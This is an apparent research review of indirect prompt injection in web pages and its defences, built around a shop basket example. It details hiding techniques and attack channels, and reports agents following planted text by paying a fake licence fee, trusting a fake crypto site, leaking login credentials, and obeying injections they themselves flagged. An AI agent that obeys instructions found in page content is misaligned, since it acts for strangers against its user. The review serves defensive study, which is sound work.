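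The visible share may be higher than 8%. The most common sign of concealment, with 2,397 cases, was a contrast ratio between text and background below 4.5 to 1. WCAG requires that ratio for ordinary text, but most popular home pages have some text that falls short of it, and most sighted people can read much of that text. The study also counted 1,802 instructions as hidden because they were outside the visible part of the window, though people may have been able to scroll down to some of them. Still, many people who hid instructions combined tiny type, matching colours and an element placed on top, which is hard to do by accident.

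Only 281 of the concealed instructions used display:none or visibility:hidden, which also remove text from the accessibility tree. Unless the others were marked aria-hidden, a screen reader could announce about nine in ten of the instructions that site owners had concealed in HTML elements. Blind visitors may therefore be the only people who regularly encounter these instructions, as they were with hidden search spam.

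Hardly anyone put instructions in the text that authors write specifically for blind people. The study lists only one such instruction, in an image's alt text. This may be because text extractors usually discard alt text, so an author who wanted to reach a scraper would put the instruction elsewhere. However, accessibility attributes are among the hiding places listed in *10 IPI Payloads Found*, OffSeq's summary of findings from ten live cases that the security company Forcepoint examined in 2026.

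### Who writes them, and why?

Site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl. People who post to someone else's platform, such as employers advertising jobs or sellers listing goods, wrote about 18%, and users leaving comments wrote just under 2%.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the full collection by purpose. The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Number | Share |
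|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 27% |
| Exposing a visitor or correspondent as an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| Overriding the system's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, a source or a person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

A writer who doesn't want an AI company to copy a biography or a set of photographs may add an instruction meant to spoil the output of the company's scraper. That accounts for some of the overlap between the first two rows. The instruction is aimed at companies collecting data in bulk, but it can also reach an agent that visits the page once to summarize it for a user.

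Hidden text meant to reveal whether an AI system wrote a reply appears mostly around forms, forums, account sign-up and job applications. It contains an instruction to include something in the reply that a person wouldn't. A blind applicant whose screen reader announced the instruction would have to work out that it wasn't part of the form.

Theft was rare, with 13 cases on ten hosts. Promotional instructions are more common and more like the hidden keywords of early search spam, because they are meant to make AI search tools favour a page. They could also be more relevant to a shopping agent than the theft cases, since the agent's job is to choose products.

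Most of this text is long-lived. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection in that copy. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on lower-ranked sites, but job listing and shopping sites had raised rates even near the top of the ranking.

### Do models obey what they read on a page?

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different instructions from the collection, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

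| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Tree snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The errors occurred because HTML and raw responses were often too long for a model to process. A model that produces no summary can't follow hidden instructions, so the errors partly explain the low figures in the bottom two rows. Excluding the failed runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, still well below 3.9%. The real difference may be slightly smaller, because small models had the highest error rate (16.2% across all four inputs) and also followed the instructions most often.

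The researchers attribute the difference to structure, because HTML keeps the tags and styles that can show a model that an instruction is hidden or out of place. The models followed fewer instructions in HTML even though it contained more of them, which supports this explanation fairly well. HTML includes nearly all the words in the plain text, plus the comments.

The snapshot result is harder to interpret because some of the 100 instructions, such as any in comments, would never have reached the model in a tree snapshot. The plain-text figure has the same problem, since an extractor can't pass on an instruction that exists only in a header. The published rates are shares of all runs, including those where the conversion removed the instruction, so a model that received an instruction was probably more likely to follow it than the table suggests.

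The models followed the injected instructions in only 81 of the 5,200 runs, and three small models accounted for 50 of those. On plain text, the small models complied 8.0% of the time and the larger groups between 2.4% and 3.4%. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, complied in 0.6% of runs overall. They were also the most likely to point out that the page contained an injected instruction, doing so in about a quarter of runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the instruction but still followed it.

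### What happens when the model can act?

Hidden text can do more harm through an agent than through a summarizer, because an agent can click. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) gave an early demonstration that an attack could reach an agent through the accessibility tree. They used an automated search to find strings of text that made one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, take an action they had chosen. On pages from five real websites, tested with 200 user tasks each, the strings worked at least 83% of the time on every site. A string designed for login pages did less well on eleven pages outside its training set. It obtained both the username and the password on three of them, and at least one of the two on six. The strings for the five websites had no effect on two other models, so the results showed that the tree can carry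 an attack, but not that agents in general were vulnerable.

Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, used ordinary sentences and a wider range of channels. They tested agents that operate Android phones, where apps have an accessibility tree much like a web page's. Two agent systems, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each ran on two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Each test combined a routine user request, such as summarizing a note, with an instruction in one of nine places to do something else. In eight of the nine, the instruction was to open the phone's settings and report the build number. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's task.

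| Where the instruction was | MobileRun, Gemma 4 | MobileRun, Qwen 3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text present only in the accessibility tree | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Terms and conditions on a web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| A note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| A contact's details | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| A calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
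| A notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| An overlay in the app in use | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| An overlay from another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| A guide that the agent system had stored | 100% | 100% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The researchers ran five trials in each of MobileRun's four modes, so most of its figures come from 20 trials. The stored guide works in only two of those modes, so it had ten trials. Mobile-Use has one mode, so each of its figures comes from five trials and is very imprecise. Four successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The researchers also warn that settings pages left open after one trial may have made the next attack easier.

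Counting only completed attacks misses some partial failures. When Mobile-Use with Qwen 3.6 read the tree-only text, it completed the attack in two of five trials but took at least one step towards it in four.

In two of MobileRun's four modes, the agent received a screenshot as well as the tree. Adding the screenshot reduced Gemma 4's average across all channels from 89% to 62% when the system planned before acting, but raised it from 85% to 90% when it acted directly. Qwen 3.6 improved in both cases, by 7 and 12 percentage points.

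Screenshots made no overall difference against tree-only text, where they might be expected to help most because the instruction is missing from the picture. Across both models, the attack succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with screenshots and 16 of 20 without. The models had enough information to spot the mismatch, but nothing in the system made them compare the two inputs.

### Why do the two kinds of test differ so much?

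The choice of model can't account for most of the gap between page-reading tests and agent tests. In the summary experiment, the five medium-sized models, including a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, followed instructions in 0.6% of runs. When MobileRun used that model's same-sized successor, attacks succeeded in 54% of trials on average. When Mobile-Use ran on the same successor, they succeeded in 15% on average. The software around the model and the design of the test evidently matter a great deal.

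The results differ partly because the instructions did. Khodayari and colleagues used text that strangers had left on the web, often as a protest or a joke, with no particular agent in mind. Some of the instructions were for things that a model writing a summary couldn't do. Deivasigamani and colleagues wrote instructions that their agents could carry out, and usually put them in content that the user had asked the agent to read. Every agent therefore had a good chance of receiving the instruction, whereas some of the instructions in the summary test must have been lost when the researchers converted the page.

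The tasks also differ in how easily a stray instruction can succeed. A summariser reads once, and it usually has to spoil its answer to obey. A phone agent rereads the screen after every step, so an instruction can have several chances to affect its plan, and the agent can obey and still finish what the user wanted. Looking up a build number also seems harmless. An agent might well refuse to send money under the same conditions, and the Android experiment can't show how often it would.

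Which figure applies to the off-screen paragraph in the shop's basket depends on who wrote it and why. If the shop copied a stock phrase to annoy scrapers, the summary test gives a better estimate of the risk. If someone wrote the paragraph for shopping agents and tested it first, the risk is closer to the rate in the agent tests, at least for agents built on comparable models.

### Instructions on live websites

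Google searched Common Crawl for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match, and then had people review the results. The malicious category, which covers attempts to steal data or destroy files but not pranks or self-promotion, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base. It found little that was sophisticated, but expects the scale and quality of attacks to rise because agents are now more useful targets and attackers can automate their work.

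Some of the instructions Google found were meant to help. Site owners had asked AI systems to include relevant context in their summaries, and Google classed these requests as benign. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on live attacks with a visible notice telling AI agents "Do not follow the commands below", which a sensible user would want an agent to heed.

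The clearest criminal cases come from the security company Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which Mascellino (2026) reported on 6 July. Zscaler found a site posing as the documentation for a piece of programming software. Its off-screen text and structured data contained instructions for agents to buy a three-dollar licence to fix an error. The site's owner had filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for help would find it. Because attackers can bring agents to a page this way, eight pages in a million is a poor estimate of an agent's exposure.

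Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, put it in a sandbox with no spending limit, and ran it on 26 language models. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the page also openly offered the same purchase to human programmers, and Zscaler didn't test a version without the hidden text, so the four models might have paid because of the visible offer. It's also unclear whether the scheme has ever taken money from a real agent. The criminals' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the page requested.

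The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. A hidden passage near the bottom of the page described the fake as the official site. The passage was as much a false claim as an order, and all 26 models rejected the fake when Zscaler also gave them the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it read the page among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had only the fake page.

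### How well do the leading commercial agents resist?

The newest published rates are far lower than those for the Android agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that this later model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

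Zero in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of some larger set of attacks, the true rate for that set could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also choose their scenarios and can keep trying.

Repeated attempts matter less than simple arithmetic suggests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for a benchmark of 14 models from several companies. *Prompt Injection Robustness* puts Mythos Preview's failure rate at 0.6% after one attempt and 4.8% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of working, the second figure would be:

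1 − (1 − 0.006)^100 ≈ 45%

The measured rate is about a ninth of that. Repeated attacks must have failed in most scenarios and succeeded early in a few. An attacker gains more by finding one of the weak scenarios than by repeating a failed attack.

Results on that benchmark varied widely between models. Attackers succeeded against the most vulnerable Gemini model 75.6% of the time after 100 attempts. Models from the same company also differed widely. In tests of agents that operate a computer, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview. A user rarely knows which model a shopping assistant runs on, and the shop that writes the page doesn't know either.

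### Does hiding make an instruction more effective?

Hiding an instruction keeps it from people who might object to it. A sighted customer who saw an instruction to AI assistants on a shop's basket page would probably have doubts about the shop, and might tell someone. There is little evidence that hiding an instruction also makes a model more likely to follow it.

Pooling the Android experiment's trials across both systems and both models gives 50 per channel. Text that was only in the accessibility tree succeeded in 38 of them (76%), compared with 40 for the terms and conditions on a web page and 41 for the note, where people could see the text. The comparison is rough because each channel had its own app, task and wording. A better experiment would run the same instruction in the same place twice and change only its style, which neither this study nor Zscaler's did.

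The summary experiment suggests that hiding an instruction can make it less effective. Models followed the instruction most often when they received plain text, which removes every sign that a sentence was hidden, and less often when they received HTML with those signs intact. On this evidence, an instruction works best when it looks like part of the page, which is easiest to achieve by putting it in the visible text.

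An attacker who posts a product review usually can't add styles or attributes to the shop's HTML, so any instruction in the review will be visible text, which an agent can receive whichever input it uses.

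## Can software tell accessibility text from concealed instructions?

About 87% of the instructions in the crawl study were invisible, and Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could help software detect them. A browser can check whether text is invisible with little computation and without interpreting it. But invisibility is a useful warning sign only if it's much more common on bad pages than on good ones, and honest authors also hide a lot of text.

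### What do the hiding signals detect?

Khodayari and colleagues used ten signals to decide whether a person could see an instruction, and one instruction could trigger several. Stanford University's *Screen Reader-Only Content* gives web authors the standard one-pixel rule for visually hidden text, and every label that uses it triggers two of the ten signals. A label below the part of the page shown in the window triggers a third.

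| Signal | Concealed instructions that triggered it | Honest text that can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast below 4.5 to 1 | 2,397 | Pale grey text |
| Covered by another element | 1,860 | Text behind a cookie notice |
| Outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 | Anything further down the page |
| Type of one pixel or less | 1,358 | Very little |
| Box of one pixel or less | 851 | Labels that use the standard rule |
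| display:none or visibility:hidden | 281 | Closed menus and panels |
| Clipping | 108 | Labels that use the standard rule |
| Stacked behind the page | 29 | Some decorative layers |
| Large offset off screen | 20 | Labels that use the older off-screen method |
| Opacity of zero | 20 | Text that fades in |

Some of these signals are much better than others. Tiny type accounts for half of the 2,703 concealed instructions and rarely indicates a genuine accessibility label, because the standard rule doesn't change the type size. Clipping is part of the standard rule but appeared in only 4% of the concealed instructions in this collection, so a detector could ignore all text that uses the rule and still catch at least 96% of them. That exemption wouldn't work for long, because anyone who can style an element can copy the rule from Stanford's website.

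Contrast, the most common signal, is also the loosest. The contrast ratio compares the luminance of the lighter colour (L1) with that of the darker one (L2), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

contrast = (L1 + 0.05) ÷ (L2 + 0.05)

Contrast ratios range from 1 for white on white to 21 for black on white. The study used WCAG's minimum of 4.5 as its threshold, so the signal counts text that fails an accessibility standard as concealed. Mid-grey text (#777777) on white has a ratio of about 4.48, so it would be flagged even though most sighted people can read it. A threshold close to 1 would better separate invisible text from faint text, although an attacker could then choose a colour with a ratio just above it.

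### How many honest pages are there for each injected one?

The study found instructions on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, or about eight per million. Suppose that 15% of all pages contain visually hidden text. That would be 180 million pages:

180,000,000 ÷ 9,676 ≈ 18,600

Software that flagged every page with visually hidden text would therefore raise about 18,600 false alarms for each true one, even if it caught every injected page. The surveys described earlier provide rough alternatives to the 15% figure. Skip links are a reasonable stand-in for visually hidden text because many are visually hidden at first.

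| What triggers the alarm | Share of pages | False alarms per injected page |
|---|---|---|
| Visually hidden text (illustrative figure) | 15% | 18,600 |
| A skip link (WebAIM, 2025) | 13.7% | 17,000 |
| A skip link (HTTP Archive, 2025) | 24% | 29,800 |
| Low-contrast text (WebAIM, 2026) | 83.9% | 104,000 |

These ratios make the signal look better than it is, because many of the 9,676 pages had their instructions in HTTP headers or comments, which have no drawn element to measure. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed concealed HTML elements on only 1,735 pages across all their sources. With that count, the 15% assumption gives more than 100,000 false alarms for each true one. If every instruction that disappeared before they checked had also been concealed, the figure would still be about 60,000.

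Before a detector looks at a page, the odds that the page contains an injection are about 1 to 124,000. If visually hidden text is on every injected page and 15% of other pages, finding it multiplies those odds by less than seven. To reach even odds, the detector needs evidence that multiplies them by 124,000. Four independent signals, each 20 times as common on injected pages as on others, would be enough, since together they multiply the odds by 160,000. Real signals overlap, so a detector would probably need more.

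The injection count is a minimum, but even if there were a hundred times as many injected pages, the first ratio would still be 186 to 1 and the simple alarm still wouldn't work. The bigger problem with the undercount is that nobody knows how often the missing instructions, such as those in other languages, are hidden. A public crawl also misses pages that a site serves only to AI agents, a form of cloaking that Zychlinski demonstrated in *A Whole New World* (2025).

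A general crawl may not resemble the pages that agents visit. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. The agent's own classifier had flagged roughly 603,000 of them, and the researchers added others that matched typical phrases. Three language models then voted twice on each page and confirmed 58,036 injections. Even if all of these came from the classifier's flags, only about one flag in ten was correct by that standard.

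### Which clues work better than invisibility?

A detector can also check what the hidden text says and what it's attached to. The table applies four such clues to five pieces of text that might be on the shop's basket page, none of them visible on screen.

| Hidden text | Attached to a control? | Short? | Fits what is visible nearby? | Tells the reader to change its task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
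| "Remove item" on the bin button | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Was" before the old price | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Item removed" in a live region | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A summary of delivery areas for AI assistants | No | No | Nothing to compare | No |
| An instruction to AI assistants | Not usually | Sometimes | Not usually | Yes |

A detector that relied only on whether hidden text was attached to a control would correctly accept the bin's label but wrongly reject "Was" and the status message, which are also legitimate. It would also wrongly accept an instruction that someone had placed inside a button.

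When a control has words on it, a program can easily check whether its label agrees with them by applying Label in Name. When a button shows only an icon, a model has to judge whether its label fits the picture. Authors usually write hidden text to add something the visible text lacks, so a detector should look for contradictions rather than require a match.

A length limit would catch some concealed instructions, since most genuine accessibility labels are only a few words long. But the ten most common instruction templates in the crawl study range from about six words to nearly forty, and the shortest are no longer than a typical link label.

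The most informative clue is a command to abandon the current task, which 99% of the collected instructions contained. A detector shouldn't rely on mentions of an AI, because only two of the ten most common templates include one. Imperative verbs aren't enough either, since ordinary accessibility text such as "Remove item" and "Skip to main content" also uses them.

Even a simple phrase search uses this clue well. Khodayari and colleagues' list of phrases matched 20,350 Common Crawl pages, 9,676 of which contained instructions. Nearly half of the matches were correct, compared with one in 18,600 for visually hidden text. But the search can't show how many instructions it missed, and an attacker can avoid it with new wording.

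Many of the wrong matches were in tutorials, which normally display such phrases for people to read, whereas someone trying to steer an agent has a reason to hide them. Invisibility is therefore more useful as a second test, after a detector has found suspicious wording. The study's reviewers did something similar when they prioritized matches that showed signs of concealment.

### Can a screenshot settle the matter?

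Software could also compare the accessibility tree with a screenshot. For each piece of text in the tree, it would find the matching area of the screenshot and use text recognition to check whether the words were there. This would detect many hiding methods, including an image placed on top of a paragraph, without a list of suspicious styles.

The comparison is most useful for finding words that appear on the screen but not in the accessibility tree, such as the basket's service charge. Many pages use aria-hidden, but often on icons without words, so a missing price should stand out.

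Text that is in the accessibility tree but missing from the screenshot is much more common. It includes every visually hidden label, every aria-label on an icon and most alt text. Checking for this mismatch is another way of testing for invisibility, so it has the same base-rate problem.

*The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a related check developed at the online marketplace eBay. The check compares the text in the DOM with the browser's computed styles, on the principle that an agent shouldn't reason about anything its user can't see. It blocks text that is less than 10% opaque, has a font size near zero or is positioned outside the window. It makes exceptions for aria-labels and for text that is merely further down the page.

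Lan and Kaul give an offset of 9,999 pixels to the left as an example of malicious hiding, but WebAIM still recommends the off-screen method for legitimate labels. If the shop hid "Was" that way, the firewall would stop the request before the page reached the agent's main model. If the shop used the one-pixel rule, the published conditions wouldn't catch "Was", but they also wouldn't catch an instruction hidden by the same rule or placed in an aria-label.

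In a test with 1,000 attacks, this first check stopped 13.1%. A cloud model then looked for manipulative content, and a final check examined the agent's actions. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded against the full system. The test included only attacks, so it doesn't measure how many honest labels the firewall would block.

Deivasigamani and colleagues' Android experiment suggests that giving a model both the accessibility tree and a screenshot does not replace comparing them. A separate program probably has to compare the two and flag for the model any words missing from the screenshot.

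### How well do trained detectors perform?

In *BrowseSafe* (2025), Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues built a test collection of 14,719 malicious and benign pages. Ordinary websites contain comments, hidden form fields and hidden accessibility text. If only the malicious pages had these features, a detector could score well just by looking for them, so the researchers added harmless examples of them to both groups.

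The detectors were less accurate on pages with these additions. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of attacks caught and the share of benign pages passed. Across more than 20 detection models, it was about 90% on pages without the additions and about 81% on pages with three. Only 44 pages had none, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But accuracy stayed near 81% as the number of additions rose to 12, which suggests that the models partly treated complicated markup as a sign of an attack.

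The models were better at detecting hidden attacks than visible ones. Their average balanced accuracy was 90.9% for instructions in comments and 87.4% for hidden text, but about 75% for instructions written into visible paragraphs. This gives attackers another reason to use visible text.

The harmless accessibility text in BrowseSafe was artificial, and the researchers built the pages from templates. Chen and colleagues made pages closer to ordinary websites by rewriting real ones to remove private information while keeping their HTML structure, styles and layout. Their benign pages therefore probably contain much genuine accessibility markup. Each page has two copies that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Any genuine labels appear in both copies, so a detector can't use their presence to tell which copy contains the injection.

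The researchers used these pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model that gives each page a score, with a higher score meaning that an injection is more likely. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training included this one:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(0.5 − attacked score + clean score))

The penalty is close to zero when the attacked copy scores well above the clean one, and it grows when the scores are similar or the clean copy scores higher. This trains the model to respond to the injection itself, because the two copies are otherwise identical.

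They tested BrowseSafe-Guard and 16 other models on 18,350 pages, half of them clean. The general-purpose models received written instructions for detecting injections but no special training. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Clean pages flagged, HTML | Clean pages flagged, tree | Attacks caught, HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 5.8% | 98% |
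| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 13.8% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 19.1% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 4.8% | About 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 71.1% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 4.7% | 11% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is clearly the best of these on HTML, but half the pages in the test contained attacks. If only eight pages per million contained attacks, it would raise about 1,700 false alarms on HTML for every attack it caught. A stricter setting reduces the false-alarm rate on the tree from 5.8% to 1.2%, but also reduces the share of attacks caught from about 92% to 83%.

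Neither benchmark's main results show how often a detector mistakes a screen reader label for an attack. BrowseSafe++ also can't test the comparison between tree and screenshot, because Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if the injection appeared in the HTML, the Markdown, the tree and the screenshot. Otherwise, they moved the injection and tried again. Developers who want to know how their detector treats accessibility text would have to run it on ordinary pages with genuine hidden labels and count how many it flags.

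False alarms can keep an agent from completing its tasks. In one experiment, BrowseSafe-Guard screened pages for an agent that ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and replaced any page it flagged with a notice. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but also 6.9% of clean pages. Without any attack, the agent completed 91.2% of its tasks with the detector and 97.9% without it. When an automated attacker could rewrite each injection up to 64 times, it succeeded in 84.2% of tasks with the detector and 93.6% without it.

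A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. A developer who uses a model as a detector therefore needs software to act on the warning, rather than leaving the response to the model.

### Does it help to know who wrote the text?

An attacker can easily reword an instruction but will find it harder to disguise which script put it on the page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes INTACT, a system that records which party created or changed each element and what the element can do, such as open another page if it's a link or nothing if it's a plain paragraph. INTACT shows the model one element at a time, so the text of an advertisement can't affect its decision about the payment button. It also asks the user before acting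 on anything from a third party.

Browsers don't provide this record of authorship. When a shop's page runs an advertiser's script, the browser treats whatever the script adds to the page as the shop's own content. On 1,270 real pages, this misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements. In tests on 1,091 pages with added attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planning stage could at most produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

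INTACT doesn't depend on whether text is hidden, so it needn't penalise legitimate labels for being invisible. But it trusts the site's owner, and site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. If the shop had written the basket's off-screen paragraph, INTACT would record it as the shop's own text. Showing elements separately would still keep that paragraph out of the decision about the payment button, though it might also separate "Was" from the price it describes.

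## Which rule of visibility could an agent follow?

Honest hidden labels are so common that an agent can't simply discard whatever is invisible, and detectors aren't accurate enough to sort every case. A developer still has to decide what the agent reads. There are four plausible rules:

1. Read only what a sighted person can see.
2. Read only what the browser tells a screen reader.
3. Read what either of them receives.
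4. Read everything, with each piece marked by where it came from and who could perceive it.

A developer who chooses an agent's input also chooses something close to one of these rules. A screenshot roughly corresponds to the first rule, an accessibility tree snapshot to the second, and the two together to the third. Untrimmed HTML is closest to the fourth, but it lacks the marks that rule requires.

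### What is each rule good for?

Under the first rule, the agent and a sighted user work from the same evidence. If the agent reports a price, the user can look at the page and check it. Lan and Kaul's firewall follows this rule, and it would keep out most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web. But the agent also loses legitimate hidden labels.

The second rule has a published definition and gives the agent short, clear names for controls. Chromium's proposal to leave aria-hidden content out of the format it prepares for AI is a step towards it. The rule works only if page authors supply an equivalent for whatever they hide from screen readers, as large shops sometimes do. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, found that Booking.com hides its displayed price from the accessibility tree and puts a copy for screen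 readers in a collapsed element beside it. Amazon does the same. An agent that reads only the tree gets the right price on those sites but misses the service charge on the basket page, where the shop supplied no copy.

Under the third rule, the agent receives everything that either kind of customer could learn. It also receives Booking.com's price twice and has to recognise that both refer to a single charge. The rule doesn't specify which version to believe when the visible and accessible versions differ, as with a button that shows "Buy" but has the accessible name "Start monthly plan".

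The fourth rule lets the agent use such differences as information. If a price is marked "seen only", the agent has a reason to look for a spoken copy and to be suspicious if there isn't one. But the agent reads more hostile text than under any other rule, and the marks protect it only if they are accurate and something makes the agent respect them.

Parts of the fourth rule already exist. Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend that agents record each element's source and whether the user can see it, though they haven't tested this. Iqbal's INTACT goes further by combining the DOM, the accessibility tree and its record of authorship. It keeps elements that the accessibility tree omits, such as hidden form fields, because the browser still submits them with the form. INTACT's published record has no simple entry for whether a sighted person could see the element. Software could probably add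 one from the computed styles that Lan and Kaul's firewall already checks.

### How do the rules treat the shop basket?

| Text on the basket page | Sighted view only | Screen reader only | Either | Everything, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current price | Read | Read | Read | Seen and heard |
| The aria-label "Remove item" | Missed, apart from the icon | Read | Read | Heard only; names a button |
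| The visually hidden word "Was" | Missed, apart from the line through the price | Read | Read | Heard only; next to a price |
| The service charge marked aria-hidden | Read | Missed | Read | Seen only; no spoken copy |
| The returns policy in a closed panel | After opening | After opening | After opening | Closed; a button opens it |
| The HTML comment | Left out | Left out | Left out | Reaches no customer |
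| The off-screen paragraph for AI assistants | Left out | Read | Read | Heard only; attached to nothing |

These results follow from how browsers treat each kind of text, not from measurements. The experiments on INTACT and similar systems tested parts of the fourth rule, but none compared all four rules.

The service charge is the strongest argument against relying on the accessibility tree alone, because an agent that misses it reports the wrong total. An agent that also sees the screen can check whether the shop had a good reason to use aria-hidden by looking for the same amount elsewhere in the tree. If it finds a copy, as on Booking.com, it should count the price once. Otherwise, it should include the charge and mention that the tree omits it.

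The sighted view is the only rule that leaves out the off-screen paragraph, but the shop could defeat it by moving the paragraph into ordinary visible text. If the paragraph is an honest summary of delivery areas, a blind customer would hear it and might well use it, and an agent that left it out would miss that information. Reading the paragraph is dangerous only if its words can make the agent do something its user didn't ask for.

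### Belonging to the page and having authority

The word "visible" doesn't distinguish between text that belongs to the page, which the agent can use as information, and text that may direct the agent. A developer can let the agent use every word on the page as information without letting any of them direct it.

On that view, the price, the charge, the labels and the returns policy belong to the basket page. The off-screen paragraph does too, because the shop has said it to part of its audience. The agent should treat that paragraph with more caution, though, since a sighted user can't easily check it. The comment doesn't belong, because customers don't ordinarily receive it. None of the seven has authority over what the agent does. That authority comes from the user and, within limits, from the developer.

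Accessibility practice already treats a label as a statement about its own control. The accessible name "Remove item" lets a blind customer know what the button does. It doesn't instruct the customer to remove anything, and it has no bearing on the payment button further down. In the standards, names and descriptions are properties of particular objects, and a person decides what to do after hearing them. The standards don't extend this to AI agents, so it is an inference that an agent should treat labels the same way and give them no wider authority.

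INTACT provides a test of this inference, because it shows its model each element separately and so enforces something very similar. Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey them, to simulate an agent that an attacker had already persuaded. The attacks were of two kinds:

| What the inserted text was about | Attacks | Got past a conventional planner | Got past INTACT's planner |
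|---|---|---|---|
| A different element on the page | 545 | 74% | 1.5% |
| The attacker's own element | 546 | 72% | 24% |

Text about other elements almost never worked once the system limited each label to its own control. Text about its own element got past the planner about a quarter of the time, although INTACT would still have prompted for consent. In most of those cases, the planner chose to click a "Continue" button that the attacker had added, because the button on its own looked like the next step of a form.

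The principle carries over to agents, but it doesn't protect them from a mislabeled control. A blind customer has the same problem with a button named "Remove item" that adds gift wrapping. Both can guard against this by checking what the control does before relying on it, and checking the basket again afterwards.

An agent that considers every element alone also can't connect the word "Was" with the price beside it. INTACT's planner can't compare values across elements, so it would struggle to choose the cheaper of two kettles. A label's scope has to include whatever the label describes, which may be a neighbouring price or a whole table.

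An agent also can't ignore every instruction on a page. A form may include an instruction to enter a postcode before choosing a delivery date. A customer who wants a delivery will follow it, and this isn't worrying because the instruction explains how to do something the customer already wanted to do. A reasonable version of the rule for agents is that page text can inform how an agent pursues its goal but can't add a new goal.

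That line is clear in principle but hard for a model to draw. Seip and colleagues tested an unprotected agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, against injected text. Attacks succeeded in 7.1% of tasks when the text was separate from anything the agent needed to read, and in 38.5% when it was part of the material the agent had to use. The tasks and the attackers' goals also differed between the two sets, but we would expect such a gap if the model has trouble telling a necessary step from an injected one.

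### Why does visible text earn no trust either?

An agent could follow the sighted-view rule perfectly and still act on a stranger's words, because strangers can write visible text. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) added visible pop-ups to two standard benchmarks, one for desktop tasks and one for websites, and tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers expected experienced people to recognise and ignore the pop-ups.

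On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was present, and their success rate on the original tasks fell by 47%. The words in the pop-ups caused this, since agents clicked blank ones less than 4% of the time. Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement helped only somewhat, reducing the click rate from 93.3% to 66.5% for desktop agents that worked from screenshots. Instructing the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference.

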